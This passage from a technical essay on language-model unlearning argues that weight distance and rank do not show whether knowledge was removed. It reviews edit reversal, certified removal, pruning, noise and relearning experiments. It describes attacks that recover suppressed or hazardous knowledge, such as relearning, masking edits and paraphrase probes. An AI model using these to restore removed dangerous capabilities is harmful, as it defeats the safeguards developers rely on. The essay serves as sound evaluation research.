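With ROME, the selective method restored most of the chosen answers and kept most of the other edits. It was much less successful with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama 3. It is trained to match the model with the large components dropped, so it isn't designed to recover more old answers than that cruder method does. It adds evidence that edits to different facts stay partly separate inside a matrix, even after a hundred edits. The score again measures next-token agreement, which has the same weakness as before.

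### Could a rank-one edit still be a counterexample?

A counterexample to claim 1 needs a small change, and ROME's edits are small if "small" refers to rank. But when someone can recover the old answer from the edited weights alone, the edit has probably only suppressed it, as claim 1 predicts. Such edits don't prove claim 1, because it covers all small changes, not just these.

A defender of rank-one deletion could reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of edit. Youssef et al. and Jiang et al. reversed edits that replaced one answer with another. An edit that installs "Paris" isn't designed to erase "Seattle", so it isn't surprising that "Seattle" returns once "Paris" is removed. An edit designed for deletion might work better, and it would leave no prominent new answer to remove.

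This is a fair objection to using the reversal rates to judge deletion. Patil and colleagues did test deletion objectives, though, and none of them resisted every attack. The best one stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-J's internals but gave no protection against paraphrases. Their results do weaken the explanation behind claim 1. If knowledge survived mainly because the change was small, edits of the same rank in the same layer should leave similar amounts of knowledge behind. But the internal attacks recovered anywhere from 2.4 to 99.8 per cent of answers, depending on the edit's objective. The edits may have differed in L2 distance, which the comparison doesn't control for.

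Even if an edit defeated all three attacks, that wouldn't establish that the fact had been removed. The attacks read the network's internal rankings or reworded the question, but they didn't train the model further. A stricter test could use TOFU's invented authors, for whom a retrained reference model exists. It would delete Montenegro's facts with rank-one edits, then compare how the edited model and the reference relearn them. If the edited model relearned them no better than the reference, the result would refute claim 1 for rank. It would refute the claim for L2 distance only if the updates also had a small L2 norm.

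## Can a small change remove something completely?

Rank-one edits are hard to judge partly because nobody knows every place where a language model stores a fact. In simpler systems, we can calculate exactly what removal takes. Some of these systems provide clear counterexamples to claim 1, and they help explain why language models are harder.

### Deleting one entry from a memory

ROME treats a feed-forward matrix as a store of keys and values. Suppose a matrix W is nothing more than that, and holds n facts. Each fact has a key k and a value v, both vectors of length 1, and the keys are all at right angles to one another (orthonormal). Then

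W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the product of k₁ with every other key is 0. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from W deletes the first fact and leaves exactly the matrix that someone would have built from the other n − 1 facts, so no test could recover the first fact more easily from the edited matrix than from one built without it.

The squared norm of W is the sum of n ones, so W has norm √n. The subtracted piece has norm 1, so deleting one fact changes the matrix by 1 part in √n, or 1 per cent when n is 10,000. The update also has rank 1, the lowest possible for any change. ROME's formula would make the same subtraction if the new value were zero and C were the identity. In this memory, claim 1 is false for both relative distance and rank.

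Real keys overlap. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) notes that exact recall requires orthonormal keys, and that there can't be more of these than the keys have dimensions. The keys of the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so the matrix could recall at most 6,400 facts exactly. A memory can hold far more if the right answer only has to score higher than all the others. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that the capacity then grows almost with the square of the dimension d. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the maximum number of facts, p, at p log p = d²/2, which is about 110,000 facts for d = 1,600.

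Deletion is harder when keys overlap. Suppose a memory holds two facts whose keys have a dot product of 0.6. For k₁ it returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ still leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the first fact had never been stored, and this memory returns 0.6v₂ for k₁, not zero. Subtracting everything the memory returns for k₁ would make that output zero, but it would also shrink the second fact to 0.64 of its strength. An exact deletion therefore has to separate the first fact's value, v₁, from the 0.6v₂ contributed by the second. If training had also adjusted the other entries to compensate for the overlap, those entries would need to change too.

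### A second copy

Suppose the model has two such memories in different layers, each holding the same 10,000 facts, and adds their outputs. It names an answer only if the combined signal has a strength of at least 1.5. With both copies, the strength is 2. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from the first layer reduces it to 1, so the model no longer gives the answer. But doubling the second layer's output brings the answer back, while the same adjustment to a model that never held the fact would produce no answer.

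The same subtraction now only suppresses the fact, because a second copy remains. Subtracting that copy too would complete the removal. The whole update would then have a norm of √2, compared with √20,000 for the two matrices together, which is again 1 per cent. So even if every layer held a copy, removing the fact would not necessarily require a large change, though the copies would be harder to find.

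This kind of redundancy is not enough to support claim 1. If each layer held n entries, including m copies of each fact under separate keys, removing a fact from every layer would change the weights by √(m/n). With n at 10,000, a 10 per cent change would require 100 copies of the fact per layer.

Language models seem to keep facts in more than one place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many different ROME and MEMIT edits rely on. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. The mask sets chosen positions in an edited matrix to zero, covering between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the layer, depending on the model and editing method. With the mask applied, the original answer became more probable than the edited one for 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits.

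That range overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that lacked the fact might still prefer the true answer to a given false one fairly often. By a stricter measure, the model's most probable next token matched the original model's 60 to 78 per cent of the time. The mask never had access to the answers for these edits. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit produces an exaggerated signal, that later layers attend to it too much, and that this overrides other routes to the old fact.

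### Models built for deletion

If scattered copies are the problem, a developer could keep the knowledge in one place from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this while training a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They reserved some of the weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those weights, and the researchers switched them off when training the model on articles labelled as other subjects. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

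They then fine-tuned the model on biology text until it matched a baseline model on the subject, which took 92 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed 92 million. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed only 13 million. By this test, deleting the reserved weights made biology at least as hard to recover as excluding those articles from training did, which is what removal requires. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tested an earlier version of the approach, filtering the data before training made the model most resistant to retraining.

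The deletion affects few weights, but its L2 distance isn't tiny. In a related experiment on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish, or about 3 per cent of each layer. If those weights were of average size, zeroing them would change each layer by about 18 per cent of its norm, the square root of 1/32.

*Engram Injection* (2026) describes a system closer to the linear memory. The system stores TOFU's facts in a separate bank of removable units. Adding the units raised recall of the forget set from 0.01 to 0.98, and deleting them brought it back to 0.01, while recall of the retain set stayed at 0.97. This experiment tests only recall, not relearning.

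Gathering knowledge in one place is harder after ordinary training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to do this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The method uses two mechanisms to move hazardous biology knowledge into particular experts, then deletes those experts. When either mechanism was left out, the original experts still held much of the knowledge. After the deletion, the model scored 65.9 or 70.2 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, depending on which mechanism was missing, while guessing would score about 25 per cent.

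### Removing one example from a linear model

A second kind of counterexample comes with a proof, and applies to models that people actually use. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider linear models such as logistic regression, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Training minimizes

L(w) = sum of the losses on n examples + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

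where the last term penalizes large weights. This loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point w*.

At w* the total gradient is zero. If Δ is the part of it that comes from one example and that example's share of the penalty, the gradient on the remaining data must be −Δ. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, which describes the curvature of the new bowl. One Newton step, which jumps to where the bottom would be if the curvature were constant, gives

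w(unlearned) = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Suppose a model has one weight and its input is always 1, so it learns to predict a single number. If the loss is half the squared error and λ is 1, training sets the weight to half the average of the targets. With targets of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, the average is 4, so w* is 2. Removing the 12 gives Δ = 2 + (2 − 12) = −8 and H = 4 + 4 = 8. The step is Δ/H = −1, which moves the weight to 1. Retraining on the four remaining targets also gives exactly 1.

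Now suppose there are 499 targets of 2 and one of 12. The weight starts at 1.01, Δ is −9.98 and H is 998, so the step is −0.01. This again moves the weight exactly to where retraining would put it. With a training set a hundred times larger, the step is a hundred times smaller, but the removal is just as complete.

This happens because Δ comes from one example, while H adds up the curvature from all the others. If each example's loss gradient has length at most C, the step has length at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). When Guo and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest steps and removing typical ones the smallest.

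### What the guarantee covers

With squared error, the curvature is constant, so one step lands exactly on the new lowest point. With logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses slightly. Guo and colleagues prove that the leftover gradient is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where γ limits how fast the curvature can change. This bound also shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows.

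A model can be very close to one retrained without the deleted example and still reveal that the example was in its training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each example affects only its own weight, and that weight is zero if the model never trained on the example. Shrinking the weight to 0.000001 brings the model extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

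They hide the leftover by adding a random linear term to the loss when they first train the model, before any deletion request. The retrained reference also includes this randomness. If the noise is large enough compared with the leftover, the result meets the formal definition of unlearning with δ = 0. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities that removal and retraining produce weights in any given set differ by at most about 11 per cent. This holds for every set of weights, so it also limits what an attacker could learn by training the model further.

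The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, and what is left over from each deletion adds up until the developer has to retrain. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize scenes, using features from an image network trained on public data. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, but the classifiers could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. They did the same with a film review classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, and removing an example took 0.07 seconds. However, the deletion changed only the final linear classifier, not RoBERTa itself.

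### Why the proof doesn't carry over

A language model's loss is non-convex and has many low points. Training may reach a different one depending on where it starts and the order of the data. Retraining therefore has no single result for a Newton step to approximate, and the low point nearest to the current weights may not be one that retraining would reach.

The size of the error is another problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, show that after one Newton step, the distance to the retrained weights is at most

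(M/2) × ‖H⁻¹‖ × (distance from the original to the retrained weights)²,

where M limits how fast the curvature changes. In a linear model, the penalty on large weights keeps H⁻¹ small. In a deep network, the loss may be almost flat in some directions, and dividing by a curvature near zero makes H⁻¹ enormous.

They deal with this by adding a constant λ to the curvature and limiting the norm of the weights to C during training. The error is then at most 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λmin), where λmin is the lowest curvature in any direction. This bound is valid, but if λmin is zero or negative, as it can be when the loss isn't convex, the bound is at least 2C. Any two models with norms of at most C are already within 2C of each other, so the bound doesn't show that the step achieved anything.

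The certificate then depends on adding noise to the weights. By Zhang, Dong and colleagues' formula, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.0001 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 8.7C on every weight, even though all the weights together have a norm of at most C. They acknowledge that values of ε below 1 are sometimes hard to achieve in deep networks.

Other methods avoid the Newton step. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that earlier proofs for non-convex losses set the noise using a smoothness constant that is hard to compute for a modern network. It uses noisy fine-tuning instead, which Ren and colleagues describe as the usual approach for such losses. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), the guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy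 procedure. A guarantee that depends on so much noise doesn't show that a small update can remove knowledge from a deep network.

Having many weights can make removal harder even when the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models in which the number of weights grows along with the number of examples. When both grow a hundredfold, the error left after one Newton step falls only tenfold, while the error left after two steps falls a thousandfold.

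### How far away is a retrained language model?

TOFU's retrained references provide a direct measurement for language models. They meet the definition of removal automatically, so their distance from the original model shows how large a change can be enough. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues define L2 distance as distance from the original model and list it for both the references and the unlearned models in the same column.

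The table compares these references with four dense methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU. The last two columns show how much extraction strength (ES) rose after one epoch of relearning on the forget and retain sets together.

| Model size, authors to forget | Distance: reference | Distance: dense methods | Rise in ES: reference | Rise in ES: best dense method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 2 | 2.8 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
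| 1 billion, 10 | 3.0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.237 |
| 1 billion, 20 | 3.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| 3 billion, 2 | 4.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| 3 billion, 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 0.016 | 0.189 |
| 3 billion, 20 | 5.3 | 1.3 to 3.1 | 0.012 | 0.339 |

The pruned models' weights moved by 111 to 192, yet more knowledge returned in these models than in the references. A model from which the knowledge is completely removed can therefore be much closer to the original than the pruned models are.

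The references are also close in relative terms. In another experiment on the smaller model, Chen and colleagues set the largest 3 per cent of the weights in each row of the feed-forward matrices to zero, which moved the model by 236. That distance is the norm of the zeroed weights, so the norm of the whole model is at least 236. The reference for 20 authors is 3.3 away, or less than 1.4 per cent of the model's norm. If 1.4 per cent is small, claim 1 is false for this language model, because retraining is an unlearning method, though it takes a lot of compute.

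A defender of claim 1 could set the limit for "small" just below the reference's distance, so that all the dense methods count as small changes and removal counts as a large one. Every dense method in the table did move less than the corresponding reference, sometimes by a factor of almost ten, which might suggest that they stopped too early.

But most of the reference's distance probably doesn't come from the missing authors. Removing 20 authors instead of 2 increased the distance by only 17 per cent for the smaller model and 11 per cent for the larger one. Extending the trend back to zero authors gives a distance of about 2.7 for the smaller model. This suggests that two models trained on all the authors could be almost as far apart just because their training runs differed. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) also treats the final weights as depending on data order and random noise in training.

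If so, a model that lacks the knowledge might exist much closer to the original than these references are. Moving an unlearned model as far from the original as the reference is wouldn't by itself help. When the larger model had to forget 20 authors, RMU moved it farther than any other dense method did, yet the most knowledge returned after RMU.

### One document or many

Certified removal deletes the influence of a training example on a model. When many examples support the same fact, completely deleting the influence of one can still leave the fact in the model.

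If 100 of the 500 targets in the earlier one-weight model are 12 and the rest are 2, the weight is 2. Removing one 12 moves the weight to 1.992, exactly where retraining without that example would put it, but the weight still reflects the other 99. Removing all 100 moves it to 1, a step 125 times as long, because the examples all pull the weight in the same direction. So when a fact appears in many documents, the small step that removes one document doesn't indicate how large a step is needed to remove the fact.

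Repetition also seems to affect how a language model stores text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that the Pythia models can continue word for word. For passages that had appeared in the training data at most five times, the weight updates from other training data were on average almost at right angles to the direction that would change the model's memory of the passage. This resembles the memory with orthonormal keys, and it may be why these passages survived without frequent repetition. For passages that had appeared more often, updates from other training data weakened the memory, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it.

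Eichin and colleagues stopped models from reciting memorized passages by changing a small set of influential weights. But a model can lose the wording of a passage and still retain its information from other documents.

Removing a fact therefore requires finding all the documents that support it. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that missing even a small share of the Spanish stories made the model trained on the filtered data much better at Spanish. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* adds that a model may be able to infer a forgotten fact from related facts it keeps. If a developer deletes every statement that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction but leaves descriptions of her novels, the model may still be able to work out her genre.

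## Can a large change leave the knowledge recoverable?

Claim 3 is that if a method changes the weights a lot, the knowledge is gone. The pruned language models are evidence against this, because their weights moved much farther from the original than the retrained references' weights did, yet more knowledge came back. Someone can even move a model's weights very far without changing any of its knowledge.

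### Moving the weights without changing the model

A feed-forward layer passes its input through a set of hidden units and adds up their weighted outputs. The order of the units makes no difference to the sum. Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its result is negative:

y = 1 × max(0, 4x₁) + 2 × max(0, x₂).

Its first matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), one for each unit, and its second matrix is the single row (1, 2). For the input (1, 3), the layer returns 4 + 6 = 10. Swapping the two units changes the rows of the first matrix to (0, 1) and (4, 0) and the second matrix to (2, 1). The layer still returns 10, and its output for every other input is also unchanged, but all six weights are different. The L2 distance between the two versions is √(16 + 1 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6, which is more than the norm of the original weights, √22 or about 4.69.

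Further training affects both versions in the same way, because each unit receives the same gradients in its new position as in its old one. Suppose NPO has only suppressed what a model knows about Carmen Montenegro, and the developer then shuffles the hidden units. The shuffled model gives the same answers as before the shuffle and relearns the facts just as quickly, but its weights are far from the original model's. A developer can do this to any model whose knowledge is only suppressed, and each resulting model is a counterexample to claim 3.

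Shuffling the units of a real model can move its weights a long way. If different units' weights are roughly at right angles, a random shuffle moves the feed-forward weights by about √2 times their norm. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, the largest feed-forward weights alone have a norm of 236, so a shuffle would move the weights by more than 330, nearly three times as far as Selective Pruning did.

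Rescaling is a second symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the example layer's output unchanged. Rescaling also preserves the output exactly in Llama and Qwen models. Each of their hidden units multiplies two projections of the input, only one of which first passes through an activation function. A developer can scale the other projection up and the next matrix down by the same factor.

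Rescaling also changes how large a given update looks. Suppose an unlearning method switches off unit 1 by setting its outgoing weight to zero:

| Unit 1's weights: incoming, outgoing | L2 distance of the update | Share of the layer's norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 1 | 21% |
| 40, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| 0.4, 10 | 10 | 98% |

The three layers compute the same function as one another both before and after the update, but the update is tiny in one layer and almost as large as the whole layer in another. Whether an update falls within a fixed limit for a small distance therefore depends partly on how the model divides its scale between neighbouring matrices.

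Rescaling is a weaker counterexample to claim 3 than shuffling because it can change how fast a model relearns. With the incoming weight at 40, the gradient for the outgoing weight is ten times larger than before, and the gradient for the incoming weight is ten times smaller. A relearning test at a fixed learning rate might give a different result after rescaling, even though the model holds the same information.

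### Random noise in a 14-billion-weight model

Shuffling is an artificial case, and a researcher could correct for it by matching up the hidden units before measuring the distance. Random noise is harder to dismiss, because Siddiqui and colleagues used it to make image classifiers forget. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues tested noise on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with about 14 billion weights. They added independent random noise to each of its roughly 10.2 billion feed-forward weights and left the attention layers alone. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 therefore moves the model by 0.004 × √(10.2 billion), or about 404.

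They then measured accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions (WMDP-Cyber) and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after one epoch of training on retained text. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

| Model | L2 distance | WMDP-Cyber: before, then after retain training | MMLU: before, then after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3, then 58.1 | 78.8, then 79.2 |
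| Noise, standard deviation 0.002 | 202 | 58.2, then 55.7 | 77.8, then 78.2 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.004 | 404 | 56.2, then 53.5 | 74.0, then 75.2 |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9, then 55.2 | 78.2, then 79.1 |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 51.5, then 51.3 | 76.4, then 77.1 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 443 | 42.9, then 41.7 | 66.8, then 70.7 |
| Gradient difference | 507 | 24.5, then 27.5 | 72.6, then 69.3 |

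The stronger noise moved the model about 15 times as far as RMU did, but it lowered accuracy on the security questions by only 2 points, compared with 10 for RMU. The weaker noise moved the model eight times as far as RMU and had almost no effect. Both models still answered the questions, so the noise hadn't even suppressed the knowledge.

This is because random changes mostly cancel. In the earlier last-layer example, 4,096 changes of 0.001 all pushed one word's score down, lowering it by 4.1. If each weight had instead moved up or down by 0.001 at random, the score would typically change by only 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.064. The L2 distance would be the same.

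The noise results also show that a relearning test can mislead if it is judged only by the change in accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained the noisier model on retained text, its accuracy on the security questions fell by nearly 3 points, whereas accuracy rose by 7 points for RMU. The noisier model had forgotten almost nothing and so had little to recover, which means that its lack of improvement is not evidence that it resists relearning.

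The gradient difference model is the best evidence for claim 3 in this comparison. Its weights moved farthest, it scored no better than guessing on the security questions, and retain training raised its score by only 3 points. Chen and colleagues class it as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, although it scored higher on MMLU than their own pruned model. Retain training is a weak test, so the forgetting may not have been as durable as it looks. Either way, noise moved the weights by 404 and gradient difference moved them by 507, but the two had opposite effects, so the distance can't have decided the outcome.

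### Pruning, NPO and RMU compared

The models in this experiment had forgotten different amounts before anyone tried to restore the knowledge. TOFU allows a better comparison because it has retrained reference models and a stronger relearning test, which uses the forget and retain sets together. These results are for the 3-billion-weight Llama model, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. A lower extraction strength (ES) means better forgetting.

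| Method | L2 distance | ES after unlearning | ES after relearning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning | 192 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.20 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.70 |
| Retrained reference | 5.0 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.02 |

Selective Pruning moved the weights about 127 times as far as NPO, but the pruned model had more of the forgotten text after relearning. Part of this difference existed before relearning, because pruning had left an ES nearly three times the reference's. But the pruned model's ES also rose more than NPO's during relearning. RMU and NPO moved the weights equally far, yet RMU's ES rose more than three times as much as NPO's.

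The starting scores are closest in the case with two authors to forget, where Selective Pruning started at 0.123 and NPO at 0.119. Pruning had moved the weights a distance of 192, compared with 1.0 for NPO. After relearning, the pruned model scored 0.330 and the NPO model 0.187. So a very large change left the knowledge easier to recover than a small one did, even though both models had seemed to forget about equally well.

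This ordering doesn't always hold. With 20 authors to forget, ES rose slightly less for the pruned model (0.29) than for the NPO model (0.34). On the 1-billion-weight model, the two methods started with almost the same average ES, at 0.124 and 0.126, and it then rose by 0.11 with pruning and 0.21 with NPO. These exceptions don't support claim 3, because in every case the pruned model relearned much faster than the reference.

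Chen and colleagues also compared the two pruning methods at nearly equal distances from the original, using the smaller model with 20 authors to forget. At a distance of about 88, ES rose by 0.173 after Selective Pruning and by 0.079 after Forget-Retain Pruning, which chooses its weights using the idea behind the alignment gap. At about 121, the rises were 0.144 and 0.049. Distance doesn't explain these differences, since it was nearly equal within each pair. The placement of the changes may not fully explain them, because Forget-Retain Pruning also left the model with lower utility in both pairs (0.37 instead of 0.50 at a distance of about 121).

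RMU's result also depends heavily on the test. On the larger model with 20 authors to forget, its ES reached 0.058 after training on the retain set alone and 0.075 after training on the forget set alone, close to the reference's 0.064 and 0.075. By either test, RMU appeared to have removed the knowledge. But training on both sets together raised its ES to 0.810, while the reference stayed at 0.075. Training on the forget set alone is much shorter, with 400 question-and-answer pairs instead of 4,000, but training on the retain set alone used 3,600 pairs and still didn't recover the knowledge.

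### Dominant and minor components

A model can change a lot and still relearn quickly if relearning easily reverses that kind of change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the model's internal activations.

They recorded the outputs of all 32 feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, as it read WMDP-Cyber's forget set. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the outputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. The thousands of remaining directions are called the minor components.

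Next they unlearned the forget set with gradient ascent, relearned part of it, and recorded the activations at each stage. For each component, they calculated its share of the total change in activations and how much of the change along that component relearning reversed. For instance, if unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along a component and relearning brings it back to 9, relearning has reversed seven eighths of the change.

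Unlearning changed the activations mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components. The pattern was the same with NPO, RMU and other methods, and when the weight update was limited to a rank between 8 and 64.

The first of these findings is less surprising than it sounds, because activations already vary more along the dominant components and almost any disturbance will show up there. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the typical change along a component is proportional to the component's standard deviation, so every component changes by about the same fraction of its normal range. The difference in recovery is more informative.

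They explain it with an approximate model of training. After T steps of relearning, the fraction of a change that relearning has reversed is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3 per cent along the second. Reaching 90 per cent there would take a hundred times as many steps.

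The size of the change does not appear in this formula. If unlearning shifts an activation by 100 instead of 1, relearning reverses the same fraction of the shift in the same number of steps. The remaining shift shrinks exponentially, so reducing it to 0.1 takes only three times as many steps from 100 as from 1. In this model, making a change along a dominant component a hundred times larger therefore does little to prevent relearning.

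Xiao and colleagues add a reason why longer training might not restore the minor components either. They suggest that dominant components carry what related texts have in common, so training on some of the forgotten text pushes the activations for the rest in the right direction. They suggest that minor components carry details found in only one text. If ρ is the share of a component's variance that related texts have in common, the useful signal in a batch of B texts is about √(Bρ / (1 − ρ)) times the noise. For 16 texts, that is 12 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. They argue that ρ is high for dominant components and near zero for minor ones, but they don't measure ρ.

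The analysis is a limited explanation of why large changes fail. It assumes that activations change linearly with the weights, which is reasonable only near the original model. It also concerns changes in activations, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved. The evidence best supports it as an explanation of why ordinary unlearning is fragile, and is only suggestive for updates as large as those from pruning.

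### Unlearning along the minor components

If relearning restores the dominant components first, an unlearning method should work better by changing the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues try this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before calculating the forget loss, MCU removes the parts of each activation that lie along the average activation and the leading components, usually 8 or 32 directions in all. If an activation is (10, 1) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), the loss is calculated from only (0, 1), so training can lower the loss only by changing the second entry.

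They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the model so that its feed-forward outputs on forget-set text are at right angles to the original outputs. They also combined MCU with two existing techniques. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant components from the gradients that update the weights, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is meant to make the forgetting survive small shifts in the weights.

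Like Siddiqui and colleagues, the researchers retrained the unlearned model on part of the forget set, in this case 80 per cent, and tested it on the rest. They chose the split so that the first part contained little information about the second, which makes a recovery hard to explain as new learning. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber: unlearned, then relearned | WMDP-Bio: unlearned, then relearned |
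|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8, then 53.9 | 28.0, then 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3, then 55.8 | 29.9, then 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0, then 52.0 | 29.1, then 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2, then 28.5 | 25.9, then 31.4 |

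The original model scored 57.6 on the security questions and 64.0 on the biology questions. MCU on its own barely helped, since RMU's accuracy on the security questions returned nearly to the original level with or without MCU. CIR helped much more, and adding MCU to CIR helped further. On the security questions, though, adding SAM to CIR helped more than adding MCU did.

A control experiment supports the idea that the choice of directions matters. Using MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy on the security questions returned to 37.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent when they removed the dominant directions. Removing 32 directions from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9 per cent. Both control results are close to the result without MCU.

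MCU's success could still be partly due to a larger weight change. The researchers compared two versions of MLP Breaking with CIR that had forgotten the security questions equally well. The version with MCU relearned to 32.6 per cent, and the version without it to 38.9 per cent. But the version with MCU had trained for 208 steps and the other for 96, so its weights may have moved farther. The paper doesn't report the distances needed to check this.

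The results weaken the idea that forgetting lasts only when the model is damaged. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 65.1 for the original model, while plain RMU scored 52.8 and still recovered almost all of the forgotten knowledge. The less damaged model was therefore also more resistant, whereas the pruned language models and the noisy image classifiers all lost general ability in becoming resistant.

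### Does more noise buy more resistance?

The noise in the Qwen experiment removed almost nothing, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion, which also begins with random noise, was among their most resistant methods. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, varied the strength of such a disturbance in language models. They first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they damage a copy of the suppressed model by setting its weights to

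(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

and repair the copy by distillation, which means training it to imitate the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model. With α at 0, there is no damage. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old weights is left.

In small models trained for the purpose, larger changes to the weights did make relearning harder. One model, with 100 million weights, had to forget Korean while keeping English. Its resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with α as α increased from 0.1 to 0.8. Another, with 300 million weights, had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues report meaningful gains for this model only once α reached 0.55, when the method was already discarding more than half of each weight. Most of the effect came from shrinking the old weights rather than from adding random noise, since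 changing β from 0.05 to 1 usually made less difference than changing α.

The drawback was the training needed to repair the model. At an α of 0.6, distillation used about 35 per cent as much text as the original training for the language model, and about 20 per cent as much for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, the repaired models matched models trained without the unwanted data, but this took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch.

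With too little repair, the model loses general ability instead. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of that number. In this case they only shrank the weights, without adding random noise. The original model's MMLU accuracy was 55 per cent. After repair, accuracy was 49 per cent with α at 0.25, 37 per cent at 0.35 and 25 per cent at 0.6, the last of which is no better than guessing. At the mildest setting, the balance between forgetting and general ability was about the same as for other methods.

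This helps reconcile the two noise results. In Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, the noise did serious damage, and the forgetting became selective only during the repair, which was up to 100 epochs of training on the retain set alone. In the Qwen model, the stronger noise lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points, so there was little to repair and little chance for the repair to be selective.

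The Qwen experiment may show a weak version of the same effect. Its relearning test involved training the models on retained text. Afterward, the noisier model had regained about 1 point on MMLU but lost nearly 3 more points on the security questions, while the original model's scores hardly changed. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they might not replicate.

Neither result shows that distance is the cause. Lee and colleagues varied how much of the old weights they discarded before the repair, but they don't report how far the repaired models were from the original. Distillation might have moved the weights partway back toward the original or farther from it.

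## What can weights alone establish, and what must be tested another way?

An auditor could calculate other measures from a model's weights, and one of them might succeed where L2 distance fails. But there is an argument that nothing in the weights could prove that a model has unlearned data, because training with that data and training without it can produce the same weights.

### The same weights from different data

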